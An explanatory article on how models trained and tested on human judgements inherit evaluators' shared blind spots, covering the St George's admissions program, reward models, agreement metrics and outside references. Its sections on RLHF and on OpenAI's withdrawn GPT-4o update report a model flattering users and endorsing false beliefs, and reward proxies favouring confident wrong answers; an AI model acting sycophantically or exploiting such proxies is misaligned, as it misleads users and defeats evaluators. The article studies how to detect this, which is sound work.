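# When a trained model reproduces its evaluators' blind spots, and how evaluation can detect it

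## How evaluators' errors enter a model and come back

Developers who train a machine learning model on human judgements usually rely on human judgements again when they test it. An evaluator is any person or model whose judgement is used to train or grade a model. Evaluators share some of their mistakes. A blind spot is a kind of case that an evaluator or group of evaluators reliably misjudges without noticing. If a model learns a blind spot from the people who trained it, an evaluation by the same people will tend to miss it. The model and the evaluators then make the same mistake on the same item, which is called a shared error, and no disagreement alerts anyone to it. Critics call the result bias laundering, because it makes a human prejudice look like the finding of an impartial machine.

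### The screening program at St George's

A well-documented early case began in the 1970s, when Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London and one of its admissions assessors, started writing a program to screen applications. The school rejected about three-quarters of applicants on the written form alone and made offers to about 70% of those it interviewed, so the first screening decided most applicants' outcomes. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, Franglen studied how he and his colleagues sorted the forms and designed the program to imitate them. He mainly wanted to save labour, but he also hoped the program would treat all applicants alike, which the human assessors had not managed.

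*A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), a *British Medical Journal* editorial reproduced in the AI Incident Database, describes a program that graded a medical school's applicants. The program was modified until, by 1979, its scores showed a 90 to 95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings. That year both the program and the panel graded the applicants, and the school's administrators took the match as proof that the program could replace the panel. By 1982 the program did all the initial selection.

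The program also marked applicants down for their sex and race. The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. IEEE Spectrum reports a penalty of 15 points for a non-European name and an average of three points for being a woman. In late 1986 two senior lecturers, Aggrey Burke and Joe Collier, reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, a public body with powers under the Race Relations Act. The Commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. According to a ministerial answer in Hansard (1988), the record of the UK Parliament, the Commission published its report on 25 February 1988 and the school accepted the allegations as proven.

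Lowry and Macpherson write that each year the school may have refused interviews to as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants purely because of their sex or racial origin. *Figure it out* (Younge, 1995) gives the same number, but for a single year and for non-Caucasian applicants only. It is safest to read 60 as an upper estimate.

Collier found the penalty by accident. In *a racist episode a necessary reminder* (2020), he recalls passing the open door of an office where an administrator, William Evans, was running the program. He asked Evans to enter a half-finished application as male and Caucasian, and it scored 19, good enough for an interview. Evans then changed it to female and non-Caucasian, and the score rose to 37. Higher scores were worse, so the applicant would have been rejected. The 18-point gap equals the sum of the two penalties that IEEE Spectrum reports.

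### Why the test was the source of the trouble

Franglen treated a score as correct if it matched the panel's. If he had tried a version of the program that ignored names and birthplaces, it would have disagreed with the panel on the very applicants the panel had been marking down. Each disagreement would have counted as an error, and the obvious fix would have been to restore the penalty. Every round of modification therefore moved the program closer to the panel's prejudices as well as its good sense, and a correlation of 90% or more could not show how much of the agreement came from each.

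Lowry and Macpherson conclude that the program added no bias of its own and was "merely reflecting" what the selection process already contained. "Merely" perhaps understates the program's effect. Before 1982 an application had some chance of reaching an assessor who did not share the prejudice, but afterwards the program applied the same rule to every applicant. The accounts also report no direct measurement of the panel's own bias. The penalties of 15 and three points are the program's, and the the claim that the panel had applied something similar is inferred from the close match between the two and from Franglen's statement that the rules came from data on earlier admissions. The inference is strong, but an evaluator who wants to say where a model got its bias should want the humans' bias measured too.

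Some evidence from outside the panel did exist. Younge reports that 37% of the school's non-Caucasian entrants came in through clearing, the late round in which applicants without a place take up unfilled ones, against 11% of Caucasians. Examiners who had no part in the panel's gradings had awarded these entrants the exam grades they needed. The gap was large enough to be a reason to investigate, though it does not prove discrimination by itself, because the two groups may have applied differently.

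The school could instead take comfort that about 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. Lowry and Macpherson point out that such a percentage means little unless one knows the proportion of applicants with such names, and nobody was collecting that figure.

A senior committee reviewed the program before its formal adoption and, in Collier's words, "saw nothing wrong". In 1984 Evans raised the discrimination internally, and his line manager told him to keep the matter confidential. IEEE Spectrum, however, describes an internal review that noticed the rules about names and birthplaces. Franglen assured the committee that the rules came from past admissions and would make only a marginal difference. Strikingly, he offered their origin in past human decisions as a reason to stop worrying about them. The school later said that it had no idea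 the program contained a racial element, which is hard to reconcile with the review IEEE Spectrum describes.

### What the laundering charge claims

The best-known phrase for this comes from the programmer Maciej Cegłowski, who told an audience of social scientists in Berkeley on 26 June 2016 that "machine learning is like money laundering for bias". He added that the mathematics gives the status quo "the aura of logical inevitability". He objected that machine learning gave programmers who could be accused of manipulating an algorithm a way to disclaim responsibility for the outcome. He published the talk as *The Moral Economy of Tech* (2016) on his site Idle Words.

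Citron and Pasquale (2014) used this image earlier in *The Scored Society*, a law review article on credit scoring, when they warned that credit bureaus "may be laundering discrimination into black-boxed scores". Their main concern was secrecy. Outsiders had no access to the code and the programmers' notes, so they could not test the scores for human bias. By 2019 Cegłowski had sharpened his own version, describing machine learning in lending as a way to dodge rules against discrimination and blame the algorithm (quoted in Willison, 2019).

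Money laundering is deliberate, and whether a developer means to hide a bias is something an evaluation can seldom establish. (Philosophers discuss the shifting of blame onto a machine as agency laundering.) Set intent aside and the charge comes down to three claims that an evaluator can test separately:

- **Absorption:** the model took the bias from human judgements.
- **Missed detection:** the evaluation failed to show it.
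- **Excess trust:** people trusted the result more than they would have trusted its source.

Each of these problems can occur without the others. A model may learn a prejudice from its evaluators that a good evaluation then catches. An evaluation may miss a bias that came from somewhere other than the evaluators. People may also defer too much to a model that has no relevant bias.

To support the claim that a model absorbed a bias from its evaluators, one needs to find the bias in both the human judgements and the model, and some reason to connect them. Biases in computer systems can also have other origins. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a 1996 classification by Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum that distinguishes preexisting bias, rooted in social institutions and practices, from technical bias, which arises from technical constraints, and emergent bias, which arises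 in use. Only preexisting bias fits the laundering account.

An evaluator's bias can be hard to remove from a model. Barocas and Selbst (2016), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, argue that data often lets algorithms inherit the prejudices of earlier decision makers. Dropping the offending input may not help, because legitimate criteria can carry the same information. A Jotwell review of their article draws out this point, using the St George's admissions program as its "classic example". Without applicants' surnames, the program might still have inferred much of the same information from their schools or addresses.

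Whether a test could have detected a bias depends on how its result would have differed without the bias. The test at St George's fails badly by this standard, because a fairer program would have matched the panel less well.

The evidence for excess trust is thinner. The Commission noted that many staff saw the admissions machine as unquestionable, and Collier recalls the dean telling him that he would not understand the program. These accounts describe deference, but they don't establish that the same staff would have doubted the same verdicts from the panel. Testing that would require showing staff identical decisions, labeled as the machine's in some cases and the panel's in others.

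The St George's case partly contradicts the idea that a program launders its assessors' bias. According to IEEE Spectrum, discrimination was rampant in British universities at the time, and St George's was caught only because it had written its biases into a program. The code turned what would have been a suspicion about the assessors into a number that two lecturers could take to a regulator. It is doubtful how far this advantage extends to present-day language models, which contain no line of code that subtracts 15 points for a surname, so an evaluator has to infer the penalty from the model's behaviour.

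### Noise and systematic bias

Franglen reasonably hoped to remove inconsistency, and in a narrow sense he succeeded, because a fixed program gives the same form the same score every time. But judgements can go wrong through both noise, which is error that varies from one judgement to the next, and systematic bias, which is error that leans the same way each time.

Suppose a school application deserves 70 marks out of 100, and five assessors give it 66, 73, 71, 68 and 72. Their errors cancel, so the average is exactly 70. If all five also take off five marks for an unfamiliar surname, their scores become 61, 68, 66, 63 and 67, and the average falls to 65. Adding 500 assessors with the same habit would make the school more confident in 65 without bringing the average closer to 70.

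Each judgement can be written as the deserved mark plus a bias *b* plus noise. If the noise has typical size σ and is independent between judgements, averaging *n* judgements shrinks it to about σ/√*n*, but the bias stays at *b* however large *n* becomes.

The effect of a bias also depends on how many assessors share it. If only one of the five had penalised the surname, the average would have fallen by a single mark, and that assessor would have stood out from the other four. When all five penalise it, comparing their scores doesn't reveal the bias. Collecting more opinions therefore reduces noise and the effect of one person's quirks, but it doesn't correct a blind spot that the whole group shares. A model fitted to the group's average can be steadier than any single assessor, and so look better, while still applying the full five-mark penalty.

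### Where human judgement enters a language model

At St George's, human judgement entered only through the panel's gradings. It enters a present-day language model in several ways. A developer first trains the model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, which carries its writers' opinions and mistakes. The developer then trains the model to answer questions usefully, a stage called post-training.

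Post-training commonly begins with people or other models writing examples of good answers to a range of requests. The model then learns to produce similar answers. If the writers all believe the same falsehood about, say, a medical treatment, their examples train the model to repeat it.

Ratings and comparisons come next. In a comparison, a rater reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Lambert, in slides on the method, explains that people can easily judge many goals that are hard to write down as an exact formula, such as which of two backflips is better. But without a written standard for a good answer, people checking the work can't easily mark a rater's choice as wrong.

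Raters cannot read everything a model produces in training, so the developer trains a reward model, which predicts from human comparisons which answer people would prefer. It gives each answer a score *r*. In the usual form, the predicted chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))).

Suppose that 80% of raters prefer a confident answer with a wrong date to a hesitant answer with the correct date. A reward model that fits those choices will score the wrong answer about 1.4 points higher, since the natural logarithm of 80/20 is about 1.4. More comparisons from the same pool of raters will make that estimate more precise, but the wrong answer will still score higher.

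Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that this training often involves "proxy reward models of the true objective and noisier data". The noise is the smaller problem because much of it averages out, but a proxy that consistently favours confident wrong answers rewards the language model for writing more of them, including on subjects where no rater compared answers.

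A newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, replaces the reward model with a check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or code passes its tests. This reduces the influence of a rater's taste. But someone still has to choose the problems and write the answer key or the tests, and many requests have no answer that a program can check.

The developer relies on judgement again when measuring the finished model. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and people often write the answers that count as correct. If one of those answers is wrong, a model that makes the same error gains a mark and a model that answers correctly loses one. For open-ended answers, developers increasingly use a model judge, a language model that grades the output of other models. It is cheap, fast and consistent, as Franglen's program was. But the judge has also been through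 post-training, quite possibly on comparisons from similar raters. If those raters favoured confident wrong dates, the judge may well score them highly too.

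## Why agreement with the evaluators proves little

Developers normally test a model on items it did not see in training. A model that has only memorised its training answers will do badly on these new items. But they don't expose a blind spot if the same people label both the training and test items.

### A thousand answers

Suppose raters mark 1,000 new answers as acceptable or unacceptable and get 100 of them wrong in the same way, perhaps by accepting confident answers with wrong dates. Model A marks every answer as the raters do. Model B does too, except that it correctly marks 80 of the 100 answers they misjudged.

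| | Agrees with the raters | Is right |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1,000 (100%) | 900 (90%) |
| Model B | 920 (92%) | 980 (98%) |

A developer who picks the model that agrees more often with the raters will pick Model A, which makes five times as many mistakes as Model B. If the developer then trains Model B to match the raters on the 80 answers where it differed from them, Model B will get worse.

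Agreement of 92% also doesn't show that a model is good. A hypothetical Model C that copies all 100 of the raters' errors and adds 80 of its own would also agree with the raters on 92% of answers, but it would be right on only 82%. In general, if the raters are wrong on a share *e* of the items and a model differs from them on a share *d*, the model's accuracy lies between 1 − *e* − *d* and 1 − |*e* − *d*|. This holds when there are two possible verdicts and *e* + *d* is at most one. The developer can measure *d* but can't work out *e* from the labels.

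Researchers often correct agreement scores for chance, since two people who both accept most answers will often agree by luck. The best-known correction is Cohen's kappa, one of many measures that James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, surveys:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the raters accept half of the answers, chance agreement is 50%. Model A then has a kappa of 1 and Model B a kappa of 0.84, so the worse model still ranks first.

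Reading the disagreements, instead of just counting them, can show where the evaluators were wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a grading model with web access that looked for factual errors in answers. Human checkers agreed with it only 75% of the time on whether a claim was true. When OpenAI inspected the disagreements, it found that the grader tended to identify more factual errors correctly than the humans did, so some of the remaining 25% came from human mistakes.

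However, reading disagreements exposes only the rater errors that a model doesn't share. Model B's 80 disagreements would expose 80 of the raters' errors but not the 20 it shares with them. Model A has no disagreements, so this method would expose none of the raters' errors.

### Identical scores, different truths

Analyzing the labels more cleverly won't solve the developer's problem. The raters may have misjudged 100 answers, as above, or they may have been right about all 1,000, in which case Model A is perfect and Model B made 80 mistakes. The labels and the two models' verdicts are the same in both cases, so any calculation from them gives the same result, and the developer can't use it to determine which case is real.

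Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove the equivalent result for panels of judges that give numerical scores. They have model judges and reward models in mind, but the algebra applies equally to people. Judge *j*'s score for answer *a* to prompt *x* is

*r*ⱼ(*x*,*a*) = *q*(*x*,*a*) + *b*ⱼ(*x*) + *e*ⱼ(*x*,*a*).

Here *q* is the answer's true quality, *b*ⱼ is the judge's general leniency or severity on that prompt, and *e*ⱼ is the remaining error, which averages zero over the possible answers to the prompt. Now take any quantity *h*(*x*,*a*) that also averages zero over those answers. Add it to the true quality and subtract it from every judge's error:

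(*q* + *h*) + *b*ⱼ + (*e*ⱼ − *h*) = *q* + *b*ⱼ + *e*ⱼ = *r*ⱼ.

The truth and the judges' shared error have both changed, but the two changes cancel, so every score stays the same, as does every average, correlation or measure of disagreement computed from the scores.

In the example below, three judges score two answers to the same question, and *h* is −2 for the confident answer and +2 for the hesitant one.

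| Answer | Judges' scores | Quality in world 1 | Errors in world 1 | Quality in world 2 | Errors in world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 8, 7, 9 | 8 | 0, −1, +1 | 6 | +2, +1, +3 |
| Hesitant | 6, 7, 5 | 6 | 0, +1, −1 | 8 | −2, −1, −3 |

In world 1, the panel's average scores of 8 and 6 are correct. In world 2, the hesitant answer is better, and all three judges overrate the confident one.

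Afrin and Shihab also work out what disagreement does measure. Split each judge's error into a part *c* that all the judges share and an individual part *u*, and assume the parts are independent of one another. For a panel of *J* judges,

- the variance of the panel's average error is Var(*c*) + Var(*u*)/*J*;
- the expected disagreement, meaning the judges' average squared distance from the panel's mean score, is Var(*u*) × (*J* − 1)/*J*.

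The shared part *c* does not appear in the second formula. Take a panel of five with no shared error and an individual variance of 1. Its disagreement is 0.8, and the variance of its average error is 0.2. A second panel of five has a shared variance of 1 and an individual variance of 0.25. Its disagreement is 0.2, but the variance of its average error is 1.05. Choosing the panel that disagrees less would therefore give about five times the error variance.

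The proof does not show that shared errors are common or large. How often judges err together is an empirical question, which later measurements address. In many cases world 2 is far-fetched. If a panel unanimously rejects "7 × 8 = 54", nobody seriously wonders whether the panel shares a blind spot, but that is because people can check the multiplication themselves, not because the panel is unanimous.

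### Breaking the tie

Telling the two worlds apart requires something besides the scores. Afrin and Shihab allow for either an outside reference or an assumption about how the judges' errors behave. An outside reference, usually called an anchor in papers on the subject, is a correct answer or later outcome that someone establishes without relying on the evaluators under test.

Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, take the second route. Their method identifies patterns shared across several model judges' scores and tries to separate quality from shared biases, such as a preference for long answers. Across 12 public benchmarks, it cut error by up to 26.8% compared with other ways of combining judges. For continuous scores, the method normally relies on the assumption that quality causes the strongest shared variation. This seems reasonable when a bias is mild and affects only some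 of the judges, but a strong bias shared by all of them will be misidentified as quality. Zhao and colleagues recognise that the assumption can fail, and one of their fallbacks is to use a small set of human-rated items.

Afrin and Shihab tested CARE and other weighting methods by having panels of judges pick the best of 32 answers to grade-school mathematics problems. With five judges, none of the methods clearly beat a plain average at picking correct answers. But the model writing the answers was right only 3% of the time, so the test could easily have missed a modest benefit.

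If the human raters used as a fallback share the judges' bias, the correction based on their ratings will be wrong, with nothing to show it, as Sunkavalli (2026) points out in *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation*. The paper offers a way to estimate how far a reference shares the judges' errors, given at least two judges and two references. But a bias that affects every judge and every reference equally would still be "silently credited as quality". The method also assumes that a single common factor accounts for all the shared error, and the paper's two real panels, one of humans and one of language models, both failed a preliminary check of whether that one-factor model fit.

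Medical researchers face the same problem when they estimate the accuracy of several imperfect tests without a definitive test to compare them with. *Latent Class Analysis*, an article on diagnosing the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, reviews simulations in which models with different assumptions about how the tests' errors were related produced substantially different estimates. With ten tests or fewer, the data could seldom show which model was correct, so the estimates can depend largely on which assumption the researcher chooses.

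A reference for checking evaluators has to be independent of them. Afrin and Shihab kept two judge models from different families off their panels to serve as references. The two models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on the mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. On the open-ended prompts, where a reference would be most useful, the choice of reference model could reverse the verdict.

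### What agreement does measure

Agreement scores are still good at revealing some faults, and low agreement is more informative than high agreement. If two raters differ on 300 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions that each have one right answer, one of them is wrong on each of those 300, so their average accuracy can't be above 85%. If they agree on all 1,000, their average accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

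James lists vague instructions, too little training and tasks that are a matter of opinion as possible causes of low agreement. Carelessness also lowers agreement, because a rater who clicks at random will agree with the others only about as often as chance predicts, giving a kappa near zero. These problems are worth fixing early because noise makes systematic bias harder to measure. Afrin and Shihab add that disagreement can identify ambiguous prompts and items where more labels would probably change the panel's verdict. But they warn against trusting the items that remain after the disputed ones are discarded. The discarded items may be genuinely hard cases, while items that every judge got confidently wrong stay in.

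High agreement shows that raters apply a scheme consistently (reliability), but not that the scheme captures what it is supposed to (validity). James takes this distinction from a 2008 review by Ron Artstein and Massimo Poesio, and notes that biased or oversimplified guidelines can produce high agreement. Agreement can also be high because tight deadlines push raters towards the same shortcuts, or because the raters are experts who all think alike.

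Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, gives an example from SummEval, a collection of 1,600 summaries that 16 systems produced from 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers rated every summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities, including coherence. For coherence, the experts' average rating had a reliability of 0.79 and the crowdworkers' had 0.83, where 1 is perfect. If both panels had been measuring the same thing, their averages should have correlated at about 0.81 (the square root of the product of the two reliabilities), but the actual correlation was 0.04.

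At most one of these panels could have been measuring coherence, yet both pass the usual check. The crowdworkers' ratings depended partly on the article being summarized and hardly at all on the system that wrote the summary, so they were consistent but useless for comparing systems.

Narayanan then scored the same summaries with a model judge. Its scores correlated with the experts' ratings at 0.43 to 0.61, depending on the quality being rated, but with the crowdworkers' at only 0.03 to 0.07. A developer who had only the crowd ratings would have considered the panel reliable and the judge worthless. These correlations don't prove that the experts were right. The experts could see one another's scores in the second of their two rating rounds, which may have raised their agreement.

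### OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because of sycophancy. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to endorse what the user believes even when it is false, but OpenAI also used the word for flattery, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. The company published two accounts. In a short notice, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, gives more detail.

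The update combined several changes, including new uses of feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial by itself. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also said that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

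OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good before the launch. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version also seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Thumbs ratings had also helped train the model. If users rate agreeable answers too highly, both the training and the test will favour a more agreeable model.

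Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some worried more about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but its release process did not test for it. The company weighed the testers' unease against the good numbers and launched the model because users in the trial had responded well. It later described the decision as "the wrong call".

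The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as expected. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The episode fits the pattern of shared error only in part. Users' ratings were part of both the training and the trial, but the offline evaluations missed the problem because they included no test for sycophancy. OpenAI's Model Spec, a document describing how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and that standard didn't depend on users' reactions. The two accounts give no figures for the weight of the thumbs signal and no comparison with an update trained without it, so the explanation rests on OpenAI's judgement.

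Some evidence suggests that feedback isn't the only cause of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three small open models, using three benchmarks. Before preference training, when the models had only learned to predict text and imitate example answers, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterward. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons. The study didn't test GPT-4o, so it doesn't refute OpenAI's account of why one update was more sycophantic than the previous version. It does suggest that removing thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback would leave a good deal of sycophancy in place.

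In its first account, OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In the second, it promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, take expert testers' impressions more seriously, and block a launch over behaviour problems even when the A/B test looks good. It also planned an early trial for users who volunteer to give direct feedback.

To train GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI scored responses to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal. On its offline test, where lower is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main model scored 0.052. In early trials on real traffic, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. Unlike a thumbs rating, this kind of score depends on the grader rather than on whether the user was pleased. If the same grader is used in training and testing, training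 won't penalise a form of flattery that the grader misses, and the test won't detect it.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* covers a further update, of 3 October 2025. For this update, OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts and created new evaluation sets, including one on emotional reliance. The addendum reports that responses falling short of the desired behaviour became 65 to 80% less common. Clinicians can object to an answer that the user liked, which a thumbs-up rating would not show.

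## Finding a standard that does not come from the evaluators

The clinicians gave OpenAI a standard that did not depend on users' reactions. Before looking for such a standard, whoever runs an evaluation has to decide whether the evaluators can be wrong about the question. Some questions have no correct answer, and "correcting" the evaluators on those only replaces one group's preferences with another's.

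### What counts as an error

A rater might reject a model's answer about rent control. The answer gives 2019 as the year a city capped its rents, includes an argument that the cap was fair, and is four paragraphs long.

The rater may believe that the cap began in 2017. City records can settle that, and if they show 2019, the rater was wrong about a fact. Or the rater may have disliked the answer's length, although the instructions told raters to ignore length. The rater accepts that standard and would probably withdraw the verdict on noticing the reason for it. Or the rater may think rent caps are unfair and stand by the verdict after any amount of reflection. That is a difference in values, which records cannot resolve.

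These cases need different checks. Detecting a factual mistake requires an outside reference. Showing the rater two answers that differ only in length can be enough to catch a departure from an accepted standard, even if nobody knows how good either answer is. For a difference in values, it is useful to measure whose views the ratings represent. Someone responsible for the model then has to decide whose views it should represent, or whether it should take a side.

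The standard can come from outside the evaluators, for example from the law. If an assessor at St George's had believed that women make worse doctors, the law would still have forbidden penalizing female applicants.

### Why ratings alone cannot separate mistakes from preferences

In all three versions of the rent-control example, the developer's records contain the same entry, "rejected". Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this kind of ambiguity remains no matter how much behaviour one observes.

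A person can be modelled as a reward function *R* and a planner *p*. The reward function gives the value the person places on each action in each situation. The planner turns those values into behaviour, and it contains all the person's biases and limitations. The result is a policy π, which specifies what the person does in every situation, so *p*(*R*) = π. An observer sees π and wants to know *R*. But for any *R*, some planner produces π, such as one that ignores *R* and always produces π. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no set of preferences.

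Take a rater who always picks a confident answer with a wrong date over a hesitant answer with the right one. The choices fit all of these descriptions:

- The rater wants accurate answers but mistakes confidence for accuracy.
- The rater wants confident answers and picks them without error.
- The rater wants hesitant answers and always picks the opposite.
- The rater wants nothing in particular and picks confident answers out of habit.

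The last two sound absurd, but preferring the simplest explanation does not rule them out. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity as the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Any planner and reward function that explain the behaviour can also generate it, so no such pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The degenerate explanations need only a description of the behaviour plus a short instruction, such as "value whatever this person does", so they are close to the simplest possible.

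Reversing both a person's goals and the planner also adds almost nothing to the program's length, so simplicity can't distinguish someone who wants accuracy from someone who wants inaccuracy and is bad at getting it.

A sensible explanation has to include much more detail, such as how far an irrelevant number sways what a shopper will pay and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue from such examples that the sensible explanation is more complex than the degenerate ones, but they don't prove this conjecture.

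They conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions that observation alone can't supply: beliefs about what people are likely to want or what counts as reasonable behaviour. People evidently share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

Critics reply that the same argument would wrongly imply that physicists can't use simplicity to find sensible laws. Physicists explain what they observe by laws and starting conditions, and they too could invent a degenerate explanation, such as a single "law" that lists everything that ever happens. If a preference for simplicity still leads them to sensible laws, it might also help an observer infer sensible preferences from a person's behaviour. One answer is that a person may have no single reward function to find. The simplest account of human behaviour might then contain no planner and no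 reward function, and forcing behaviour into that form could well give a strange result.

The argument also depends on the programming language used to measure simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that the sensible explanation could be the shortest in a contrived language. They assume a reasonable language, but there is no agreed definition of one.

More information about the person might help, but it doesn't remove the need for an assumption. In a comment on a later post by Armstrong, Steven Byrnes asked whether a perfect model of the human brain would solve the problem. Byrnes guessed that Armstrong would still want a function that takes a snapshot of the brain and returns its beliefs, preferences and biases. Whoever wrote that function would have to decide what counts as a bias.

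An easier option is to show the rater the correct date and ask whether the verdict stands. This assumes that people's judgments reveal their preferences better once they know the facts. The assumption seems good but imperfect. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's accounts of their own values change with details as trivial as the order of the questions.

In practice, the person running the evaluation can assume, for example, that a false date makes an answer worse, without settling the dispute about simplicity. They should state this assumption openly because the ratings cannot confirm it.

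### Disagreements that are not errors

Even experts who accept the same written standard can disagree about what it requires. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three trained examiners and 26 language models grade the same 15 essays from a mock Thai bar examination. Each grader had the question, the official grading regulation, the official answer and the candidate's essay.

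The examiners mostly agreed on 12 of the essays. In the other three, all on one question about company law, the candidates reached the right conclusion but did not cite the provision that decides the case. The regulation gives a correct conclusion 0 to 1 points if the reasoning is unusable and 7 to 8 if it is good, but it has no rule for a missing citation. Examiner A treated the omission as decisive and gave the three essays 1, 1 and 2. Examiners B and C gave them between 6 and 8 because the candidates had argued the substance of the provision without naming it.

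The three contested essays greatly lowered the examiners' agreement score. The score is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Across all 15 essays, it was 0.36 for the examiners and 0.77 for three leading models. Without the contested essays, it was 0.73 and 0.79, so the models' apparent advantage came almost entirely from one gap in the regulation.

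None of the 26 models consistently shared Examiner A's reading. On the contested essays, 22 models averaged a score of 5 or more, and three averaged between 3 and 5. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came close to Examiner A, with an average of 2.33, but it still gave one of the essays 5.5.

Suppose a developer chooses a model judge by how closely it matches the examiners' average, which is a common method. The averages for the three contested essays are 5.3, 5.0 and 4.8. A judge that graded exactly as Examiner A did would miss them by 3.7 points on average, and one that graded as Examiner B did would miss by 1.6, so the developer would reject the strict judge. A judge that gave all three essays a 5 would come closer than either, although no examiner gave any of them a score between 2 and 6.

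Akarajaradwong and colleagues did not run such a selection, so this filtering follows from the arithmetic and is not an experimental result. The study also had only three examiners, too few to tell whether Examiner A's reading is a minority view among Thai examiners generally. It does show that a high agreement score among models can hide a reading that a qualified person holds.

Examiner A made no factual error, and the regulation doesn't settle which reading is right. The Bar Council could settle it by adding a rule about missing citations, and graders who ignored that rule would then be making errors. Until it does, a developer can compare each judge with each reading separately, as Akarajaradwong and colleagues recommend, instead of with an average that nobody endorses.

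An agreed rule is even less likely for political and moral opinions. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Yang, 2025) tested seven open reward models, in one case using 493 questions from American opinion surveys. For each question, the reward model scored every possible answer. Yang converted the scores into percentages and compared them with the percentages of people in 60 demographic groups who had chosen each answer.

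How closely a reward model matched people's opinions overall depended mainly on the model. But the ranking of groups by how closely a model matched them was fairly similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The models came closest to the opinions of people from the American South and people with less formal education. The ranking was most consistent for income groups (0.91) and hardly consistent for citizenship groups (0.05).

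Yang stresses that these questions have no correct answers, so the results don't show that the reward models made mistakes. They may not show a clear political leaning either. If a model scores all the choices about equally, the conversion gives a nearly even split of opinion, and the model will seem closest to whichever groups are most divided among themselves. A developer who finds the pattern unfair has to justify a further principle, perhaps that a model should match all groups equally well.

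Yang also tested the same reward models on questions that do have right answers. In one, a Christian man and a Muslim man flee the scene of a bombing, and the Christian man later confesses. The question is who probably planted the bomb. A reward model that scores "the Muslim" highest is wrong, whatever anyone's values are. It is sensible to use both kinds of question in one study, as long as the results are kept separate.

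### Where outside references come from

When a judgement can be wrong, a reference to check it against can come from three main sources. Each has its own drawbacks and can repeat the evaluators' mistakes in its own way.

| Reference | Main cost | How it can share the evaluators' blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable tasks | Writing the problems and the answer key; each check is then cheap | The same kind of people may write the key, or choose only problems they understand |
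| Later outcomes | Waiting, sometimes for years, and keeping track of what happened | The evaluators' decisions may determine who has an outcome, or affect how it turns out |
| Slower expert judgement | Specialists' time for every item | The experts may have had the same training and read the same sources as the evaluators |

Shared error is easiest to see on tasks whose answers can be checked. Arbuzov (2026) explains in *Decision System Engineering* that repeated scores on cases with known answers can separate the parts of an evaluator's error. Suppose an answer deserves 6 out of 10 by an agreed marking key. One grader scores it on three occasions as 7, 8 and 9, and another gives it 8, 9 and 7. The variation between occasions is noise. Both graders average 8, which is two marks too generous, so they share that error. If they share an error like this on many answers of one kind, they have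 a blind spot.

This method has limited coverage. An answer key for dates can show that graders overrate confident answers about dates, but not whether they also overrate confident advice about a divorce. The two reference models that Afrin and Shihab used agreed moderately on mathematics but tended to disagree on open-ended prompts, so a check that works for one kind of task can fail on another.

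Expert judgement can cover the open-ended cases, but it has drawbacks. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of language models on the kinds of decisions that European executives make, relied on expert evaluators and acknowledges that another group of experts would have produced different numbers. Adding newer models to the results also becomes harder over time, because the organisers lose access to the original experts and would have to repeat the whole study.

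Even senior experts can share the raters' blind spots. A senior doctor who learned the same outdated treatment as the raters will approve the same wrong answer. It helps to give the experts something the raters lacked, such as the patient's later test results, a source document or an afternoon to look things up. The experts should also give their verdicts before they see the raters' scores, because those scores may influence them.

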